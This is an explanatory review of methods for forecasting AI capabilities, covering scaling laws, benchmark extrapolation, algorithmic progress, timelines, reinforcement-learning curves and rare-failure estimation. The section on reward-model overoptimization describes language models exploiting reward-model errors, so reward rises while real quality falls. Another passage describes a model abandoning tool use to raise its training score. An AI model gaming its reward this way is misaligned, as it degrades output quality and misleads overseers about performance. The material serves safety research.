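Repeated runs made logit mixing much more accurate. The team had trained extra Delphi models with different random starts and averaged their scores. Over nine choices of which small models to fit, the average error of logit mixing was 3.3 points. With only one model at each compute budget, it was 10.2. The two-step test on Delphi also used one model per budget, so it is fairer to compare its error of 16 to 24 points with 10.2.

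The hints also have weaknesses. With truncation, Delphi models below 10²² FLOP solved at most 12% of the problems, even when given the whole solution except the final answer. Beyond a tenfold extrapolation, forecasts were too low with masking alone and too high with truncation alone, so the average worked partly because the errors offset each other. Logit mixing needs a good model that is stronger than the one being tested and divides text into the same tokens. When the team used a model from within the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level. The smaller models' next-token predictions were less confident, so the same hint changed them more.

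All three methods also require problems with checked, readable solutions. These will be harder to get for tasks that no existing model or person can do reliably. The team suggests that hints could help forecast dangerous abilities or the results of AI agents' long tasks, but it tested neither.

### Letting a neural network find the pattern

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network, NeuNeu, rather than one formula for all benchmarks, to forecast how a model's scores will change during the rest of a training run. The network has about 20 million parameters. They trained it on public DataDecide runs, with 66 benchmark tasks.

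For each forecast, NeuNeu receives the scores so far and the amount of compute between them. It also receives the probability that the model assigns to each token in a sample of 256,000. These probabilities preserve information that an average loss discards, since two models can have the same average loss while one is much better on rare words and worse on common ones.

The researchers gave NeuNeu scores from the first 20% of each test run and had it predict the remaining 80%. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.3 for S-shaped curves that convert loss to accuracy. The curves had a considerable advantage because the researchers gave them the run's true future loss. On 13 tasks it had not been trained on, NeuNeu was also more accurate than curves fitted to those tasks.

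Most of its success seems to come from the earlier scores. A version that received no information about loss was nearly as accurate on many benchmarks and slightly better on ARC-Challenge. Adding only the average loss made that version less accurate on eight of the ten benchmarks in the detailed results. The word-by-word probabilities helped more clearly on some tasks, such as HellaSwag, where they reduced the error from 1.0 to 0.7 points.

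NeuNeu predicts a range as well as a single score. Ranges meant to contain 80% of the later scores contained about 75%, so they were slightly too narrow. In comparisons of two runs, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would finish with the better score 76% of the time, compared with 63% for the S-shaped curves.

This is useful to an engineer deciding whether to stop a disappointing run, but NeuNeu can't forecast a run that hasn't started, because it needs scores from the model itself. The largest model in its tests had 6.9 billion parameters, and many of its benchmarks are easy by current standards. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out that earlier studies of benchmark scaling had not tested their methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, where success depends much more on long reasoning.

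## Statistics across released models

Most of the studies so far needed a controlled series of training runs, which takes a lot of compute and covers only the recipes under test. Outsiders can instead look for patterns in the benchmark scores of the many models that developers have already released. This *observational* design needs no new training, includes models far larger than any academic team could train, and covers the effects of post-training, which pilot runs usually leave out.

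The drawback is that released models differ in many ways at once. A model trained with ten times the compute of another usually also has newer training text, a better architecture and a more experienced team. If it scores 20 points higher, the comparison does not show how many of those points came from compute. This may not matter for predicting next year's scores, as long as all these things keep improving together. But predicting what would happen if compute alone stopped growing requires separating their effects, which observational data rarely allow.

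### A few factors behind many scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyses the scores of 77 base models on eight common benchmarks. The models come from 21 families, each a set of models from one developer that differ mainly in size. The paper uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasises mathematics and code, and a third that emphasises programming, brings the total to about 97%.

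Within each family, the first factor S rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ·log₁₀C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. The slope θ was 0.52 for Meta's Llama 2 but only 0.13 for OPT, an older Meta family, so a tenfold increase in compute raised the first factor four times as much in Llama 2. A second equation, the same for every family, uses an S-shaped curve σ to convert the three factors into a score on some harder task:

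score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

The team can then express any model's ability as the training compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. Their fitted lines for the first factor alone imply that a Qwen1.5 model trained with 10²³ FLOP matches a Llama 2 model trained with about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

To test the second equation, they fitted it to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. The table compares its typical error (root mean square, in points out of 100) with that of a curve fitted to compute alone.

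| Task | Using compute | Using the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" presented its fitted curves in May 2024. A check that September found that the curves still predicted scores well for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The same method also predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a set of multi-step agent tasks, with a typical error of about 1.5 points.

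The method can also show how the value of a technique changes with scale. In the fitted curves for GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, a model equivalent to a Llama 2 trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 7% without step-by-step reasoning and 19% with it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the scores are 18% and 64%. A developer who tried the technique only on the weaker model would have seen about a quarter of the gain it gives the stronger one.

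However, these are mostly predictions of one benchmark from others. Predicting a future model's agent score this way requires its ordinary benchmark scores. Predicting those from compute requires the family's θ and ν, which nobody knows for a family that does not exist yet. Ruan and colleagues also did not correct for test questions that had leaked into training data.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

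A policymaker may care more about the best model that somebody could make from a given base than about the average one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this upper boundary from about 5,000 existing model evaluations and about 2,000 new ones. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the post-trained models at every level of pretraining compute. A model above the curve counts 49 times as much against the fit as a model the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data. They allowed 2% of models to lie above the curve because outliers are common.

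At 10²⁴ FLOP the estimated boundaries were:

| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 56% |
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

To test whether the boundaries last, the team divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted each boundary to models from one period, aiming to have 98% of models fall below it, and tested it on models from the next. For BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of that target. On MATH, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many new models scored above the boundary.

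This is limited evidence of stability, because each test covered only about three months ahead and stayed within the range of compute already covered. An error of 2 points is also large when only 2% of models should be above the line, because the true share could be double that. The S-shaped curve missed its target by an average of 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that didn't take compute into account.

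A separate analysis by model size and date covered a longer period. The attainable MATH score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Better methods explain only part of these gains, because later models of the same size have usually trained on more text and therefore used more compute. Post-training matters more for some abilities than for others, since base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval.

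Compute is therefore a better guide to the best performance people could get from a model than to how a particular model performs, and even that upper limit changes over time. This matters for anyone who infers ability from compute, including legislators who write compute thresholds into law. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, the older test of academic knowledge.

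### A dated forecast and its result

If the relation between compute and ability keeps changing, a forecaster can extrapolate from release dates instead, since the trend over time reflects both growth in compute and better methods. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025). They first fitted a straight line to the leading models' Elo ratings over time. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score.

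The paper tested six such methods on 38 older models, always predicting later releases from earlier ones. For leading models, the method described above had a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 11.9 for predicting scores directly from compute. A method that used the first principal component as an intermediate step had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but it needed benchmark results that many leading models lacked.

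One of the team's forecasting targets was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects, in which the AI must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Scores at the time depended heavily on the tools given to the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the team's simple set of tools and 62% with the best published system, so the team made separate forecasts for agents with simple tools and for the best agents.

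There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 80.9% as the highest score by the start of 2026, achieved by Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The closest match to a simple agent is mini-SWE-agent, which gives models little more than a command line and which SWE-bench itself uses to compare them. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists a score of 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent in February 2026.

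| | Forecast for January 2026 | Actual | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly equipped agent | 54% | 77.8% | 24 too low |
| Best agent | 87% | 80.9% | 6 too high |

The forecast for the best agents was accurate to within the method's usual error, and the first listed score above 87% came on 16 April 2026, three and a half months late. The forecast for simple agents was poor. Part of the gap may come from the team's limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per attempt. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the agent software, test environments and token limits. The main surprise was that elaborate equipment added only about 3 points, when the team had expected it to add 33.

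The error continued to grow. Pimpale and colleagues expected simple agents to reach 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page shows Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent on 1 September 2026, at least 16 months early. They had warned that progress might be faster than forecast because most of their data came from before models learned to reason at length. A policymaker who had treated the lower forecast as the cautious one would have been unprepared for how quickly the agents improved.

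### How better algorithms and data change the relation

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms and data by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. Published estimates vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues put the gain in pretraining at threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64, and other estimates reach 16-fold or more. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

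Effective compute combines training compute with gains from software. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and software gains are tenfold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and takes 1.8 years to increase a thousandfold. The same increase takes three years if the yearly software gain is twofold, and 1.25 years if it is 50-fold.

The estimates are so uncertain because they rely on observational data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks stop being useful too soon to track progress over long periods. Many methods also assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has pointed out that this assumption is false and could bias the estimates in either direction, and that the true rate may be nine times slower than one of the main estimates.

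Experiments can avoid this problem, but only at small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models and swapped individual components for older ones. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs (older networks that read text one token at a time) to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the individual gains.

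The missing efficiency may come from changes that help large models more than small ones. Suppose that the removable loss falls as C^(−p) with an old design and as C^(−q) with a new one. The factor by which the new design saves compute then grows as

C^(1 − p/q)

The saving is the same at every scale if p and q are equal, but if p is 0.06 and q is 0.09, a thousandfold increase in compute makes it ten times larger. Gundlach and colleagues found a difference like this between LSTMs and transformers, but hardly any between early and modern transformers. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, the change from Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain was only about 20 times.

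These numbers are extrapolated by a factor of more than 100,000 from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a small error in either slope would change the result greatly. The LSTMs may also have been less well tuned. Even so, the study gives a good reason not to apply a gain measured in small models to large ones.

A yearly rate of progress is hard to interpret because it depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers gain about 63% in efficiency each year over LSTMs, only because developers keep training larger models, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. If much past progress came from gains that grow with scale, a slowdown in compute would slow progress in algorithms too.

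Data may matter more than any of these changes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest collection reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark average 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or about 1.57-fold a year. That is about a third of the product of the two separate reductions. The recipe result fits well with the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found among transformers.

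The balance could also be different at larger scale. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully chosen text, whereas a large model may do better with a bigger, less selective collection. Many changes to the training recipe also help keep large runs stable, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures little of that benefit.

### From loss to human-level work: the Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses a scaling law to estimate when *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a human expert or a model wrote it. They argue that if nobody can tell the difference over the length of a scientific paper, the model must be at least as good at the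 work as the expert.

The loss indicates how long the judge will need. In information theory, a model's loss equals the unpredictability of the text plus a penalty for the model's imperfections. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the irreducible loss E as this unpredictability, so the penalty is the removable loss, L − E, which is also the average evidence that an ideal judge gains from each token.

A judge who begins undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, which is 2.2 nats of evidence. One judgement in ten will end up at the wrong answer, so the net evidence averages 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. Humans miss most of the clues, and the method represents this by a "slowdown factor", s. The number of tokens the judge needs is then

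k = 1.76 × s/(L − E)

For a model trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the original Chinchilla constants give a removable loss of about 0.23 nats. An ideal judge would identify the model's writing after about 8 tokens. A human with a slowdown factor of 53 would need about 400 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. The table shows the compute a model would need to pass as human over that length, calculated with the same scaling law. The three slowdown factors are roughly the 15th percentile, the median and the 85th percentile of the values that Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses.

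| Slowdown factor | Removable loss needed (nats) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | about 10³⁶ |
| 53 | 0.017 | about 10³¹ |
| 290 | 0.091 | about 2 × 10²⁶ |

The answers differ by a factor of billions, and the largest known training run has already used more compute than the last one. Nobody had measured the slowdown factor, so Epoch AI polled its own staff for it. The answers also depend heavily on the scaling law, and using the refitted Chinchilla constants lowers the middle row from about 10³¹ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

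The model turns compute into dates by projecting spending on training, the price of chips and progress in algorithms. Spending starts at $61 million for the largest run in 2023 and grows until it reaches a limit. The 80% interval for that limit is 0.0137% to 1.46% of the world's economic output, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level. The staff also lowered the compute requirement, reasoning that AI could become transformative without imitating people perfectly. This adjustment reduces a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁹.

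The published result was a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029 and an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* quotes an earlier run with a median of 2033. Epoch AI described the output as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its overall view.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but doubted several of its assumptions. A judge who knows that people update too slowly could learn to update faster. A model might also write perfectly most of the time but reveal itself through a rare, obvious mistake, so the average evidence per token would be misleading. The derivation also assumes that the statistics of language are stable enough for one long sample to represent the whole, and Sempere wondered whether this holds for texts that contain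 new discoveries. He concluded that the method gives a conditional upper bound on compute, not a date. Barnett and Besiroglu agree that imitation is sufficient but not necessary, since a program can play Go very well without playing like a person.

The upper bound depends on what E, the irreducible loss, means. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that E is only the limit for one architecture and training method on one set of data. If so, a model's loss could come very close to E while its text remained easy to tell from a human's. A paper's central idea may also depend on a handful of tokens, which have little effect on the average loss.

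### Extrapolating compute and extrapolating abilities

Despite these problems, Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* makes a reasonable case for starting with compute. It argues that the supply of useful compute is the most important influence on progress, and that broad measures of performance will be fairly predictable over short periods. It puts the chance of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%. The successful part of Pimpale and colleagues' forecast supports the claim about short periods. However, estimates of past growth in compute depend on which models a forecaster counts. Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1-fold growth a year for all notable models, whereas Epoch AI's figure for leading language models is fivefold.

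Erdil (2025) warned against a different kind of extrapolation in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter. He thinks past trends are often the best guide to tasks that AI can already do moderately well, but badly misleading for tasks that it cannot do at all. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng did not include programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images. Someone extrapolating from that table would have expected improvements in the listed abilities and missed nearly everything that people now use AI for.

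Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work exposed to current language models (20%) by the share of that work worth automating (23%) and by the saving on each task. Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better chatbot, but expects most of the economic gains to come from work that AI cannot yet do.

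Erdil instead asks how hard a task is in principle, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so learning until the age of 30 takes about 10²⁴ operations, which AI companies already exceed. They lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP, and Erdil guesses that AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. If the total starts at 10³⁰ and grows a thousandfold by 2030, and success is equally likely at each tenfold increase up to 10⁴⁵, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

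This calculation is also an extrapolation, since it assumes that compute will keep growing, and its assumption of equal chances is close to a pure guess. It differs from the Direct Approach mainly in treating a good enough algorithm, rather than a low enough loss, as the requirement for human-level work. Measuring the trend in compute cannot show which requirement is correct.

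## Reinforcement learning and rare behaviour: forecasts beyond pretraining

Developers are using a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3.

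In a common method for training a model on mathematics, the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and 4 of 16 solutions are right. The average reward is −0.5, so the right solutions are 1.5 above average and the wrong ones 0.5 below. The training algorithm makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

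Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn reward rather than to predict text, so a forecast of pretraining loss does not predict how well it will work. The training data also depends on the model, because the model learns from its own attempts. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that increasingly answered without its tools under one training method, which left fewer examples of tool use in later batches. Reward measured as a pass rate also cannot exceed 100%, and it often levels off well below that.

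### An S-shaped curve

Khatri's team modelled the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When C is much larger than C_mid, the formula is close to A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. This is the usual loss curve turned upside down, with the ceiling in place of the irreducible loss.

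The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the team measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection, making 16 attempts at each. They left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits because the early rise follows a different pattern. For the largest run, they fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The curve's ceiling was 64.5%, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 100%. When the team left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-shaped curve still gave 64.5%.

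The S-shaped curve was clearly the better choice, but this test was easier than the size of the run suggests. The constants that Khatri and colleagues report for these settings imply that the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore raise the pass rate by only about 3 percentage points, and the fitted ceilings of three repeated runs varied by up to 1.5 points either way. The forecast also concerned the rest of a run already in progress, and its extrapolation distance was 2, compared with 333 for Marin's largest Delphi model.

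### What moves the ceiling

Some choices change how high the pass rate can go, and others change how quickly it gets there. The last column of this table follows from the fitted constants.

| Run | Ceiling, A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Share of possible gain made by 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 | 93% |
| The same, with longer solutions | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 | 44% |
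| The same, with larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 | 46% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 | 80% |

A developer who compared the first two settings at 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the standard one, which has the lower ceiling. Fitting the whole curve can reveal this mistake before the long run, if the early data curves enough to determine A.

The program that generates solutions and the program that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Calculating the last layer more precisely in both programs raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A different loss function (the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates) also raised it by a large margin. The way the algorithm averages losses, rescales rewards or discourages long answers mainly affected speed.

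However, these effects depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. The resulting ceilings were all within the 2-point margin of error, even without the extra precision or the better loss function. But the extra precision still helped when they trained Scout. So an outsider who learns that a company has adopted one of these improvements can't tell whether it will raise the ceiling.

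The curve also describes only stable runs. Training with a recipe based on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many solutions exceeded the length limit. Once 10–15% of solutions did so, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. A curve fitted before that point would have forecast further improvement.

### Rival curves

Many reinforcement learning runs stop long before their scores level off. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers cannot reliably identify the score at which such runs would level off. They instead used a log-linear formula, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it eventually gives scores above 100%.

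In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both formulas on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fitted each formula to the first 200 training steps and extrapolated to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both matched the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. The team also proved that, in a simplified model of training, both formulas closely approximate the true curve over a short range, so a good fit to the early steps doesn't show which formula will hold later. Both were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

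*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports steadier fits for self-play, in which a system practises with copies of itself. The fitted S-shaped curve hardly changed when the researchers removed the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. When they dropped a random half of the data, the estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. But removing the last 30% tests extrapolation to only about 1.4 times the range of the fitted data.

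Games allow much longer extrapolations because the agents are small. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, and forecast the results at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The raw game score extrapolated badly, so the team gave each agent an Elo rating by comparing the scores of every pair of agents on the same levels. For each tenfold increase in compute, Elo rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

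At 100 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit, the forecasts were about 80 Elo points too high in both games. An agent with an 80-point advantage wins about 61% of comparisons. On the fitted lines, gaining 80 points takes a little more than twice the compute, so the agents performed as forecast for a little less than half the compute they used. This is a good result for such a long extrapolation, but Elo only ranks agents against each other, so a forecaster who predicts a rating of 2,200 still does not know what the agent can do.

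Craftax also shows that a trend can break because an agent's training data depend on its behaviour. A larger agent beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, fell behind with three times as much compute, and led again at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because agents first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller agent benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. The team doubts that one scaling law can cover all reinforcement learning environments.

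### What carries over from pretraining

Pretraining loss can still help predict the result of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues tested this by pretraining chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then running reinforcement learning on chess puzzles for 36 combinations of model and pretraining. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was right.

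Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The strength of this relation, where 1 would mean a perfect match in rank order, rose from 0.93 at the lowest level of reinforcement learning compute to 0.99 at the highest. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. The team combined the two findings into

R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀C − log₁₀C_ref)

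L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the compute for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the pass rate at a reference level of compute, C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in compute beyond that. Since a Chinchilla-type law can predict L, a forecaster can in principle estimate the result of both stages before starting either. Using the formula this way, the team estimated that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

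The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, with reinforcement learning started from 14 points between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens. These results are the best evidence that forecasts of pretraining loss remain useful after reinforcement learning, but the models were small and the subjects narrow. The slopes also became misleading when the stronger chess models neared the maximum score on easy puzzles.

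For AI agents, the training tasks matter as well as the amount of compute. Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models on artificial tasks and fitted a law to the number and variety of those tasks. With more data, adding new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that larger models reached higher ceilings in travel planning, but how much higher depended on the reward design. Under one design, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added 15.8 points. A forecast for agents therefore needs details of the training environment that companies rarely publish.

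### More thinking time

A finished model can also do better if it writes a longer chain of reasoning or makes more attempts. Training with longer solutions raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. For repeated attempts, the basic formula is simple. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model's average success rate on a single attempt can rise while the number of problems it solves over many attempts falls. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average for a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%. With 1,000 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model solves only one.

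Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern, especially in mathematics, where training raised the success rate on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, the success rate on one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The researchers also sorted the solutions by method. Training reduced the average number of different methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66, although about 13% of the trained model's solutions used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts.

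A forecast for one attempt can therefore predict a change in the wrong direction for a user who makes a thousand. That user also needs a reliable way to check the attempts to find the right answer, which exists more often for programs and proofs than for advice.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

For qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness, developers often use a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. A language model trained against it may learn to exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every output would have been too slow, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and used the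 large one to measure the quality of the outputs.

The smaller models' reward kept rising, but the real quality rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the change in real quality followed

quality = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the language model's outputs have moved from those of the original model (the square root of a statistical distance called the KL divergence). The constants α and β changed smoothly with the size of the smaller reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.4, quality would peak at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and be back at its starting level when d is 12. Someone who saw only the reward would forecast steady improvement throughout.

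Locating the peak requires some measurements of real quality. In this experiment, the large reward model made these easy to get. In practice, developers have to rely on human judgement, which is slow and can be wrong.

More recent work shows milder versions of the problem even when a program checks the answers. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, accuracy during training rose as the model stopped using its tools, but a training method that preserved tool use did better on new tests. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising. On the hardest chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred.

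### Estimating the worst case from a small test

For safety, a rare failure can matter more than average behaviour. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests, but a popular model receives billions a day. If one request in a million produces dangerous instructions, the test will almost certainly miss the problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate the risk of such failures before they appear.

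The method uses the randomness in a model's outputs. A request that the model nearly always refuses has a small probability, p, of producing the harmful answer. For a specific harmful sentence, researchers can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each token, even if the sentence never appears in the test.

The forecast depends on the few requests with the highest p. The team converts each p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the far ends of many distributions take one of three shapes. If the scores follow the shape known as Gumbel, the highest score to expect among n requests rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

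highest score ≈ k·log n + c

The team fits k and c to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. Extending it is equivalent to assuming that −log p for the worst request falls as a power law in n. In an invented example, the worst request in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The value of −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in requests should reduce it by a third.

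| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p for the worst request | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Small probabilities add up over many requests. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The team therefore also forecast this total risk, and the share of requests for which p exceeds a given threshold.

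### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main test, an AI system wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the probability for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average.

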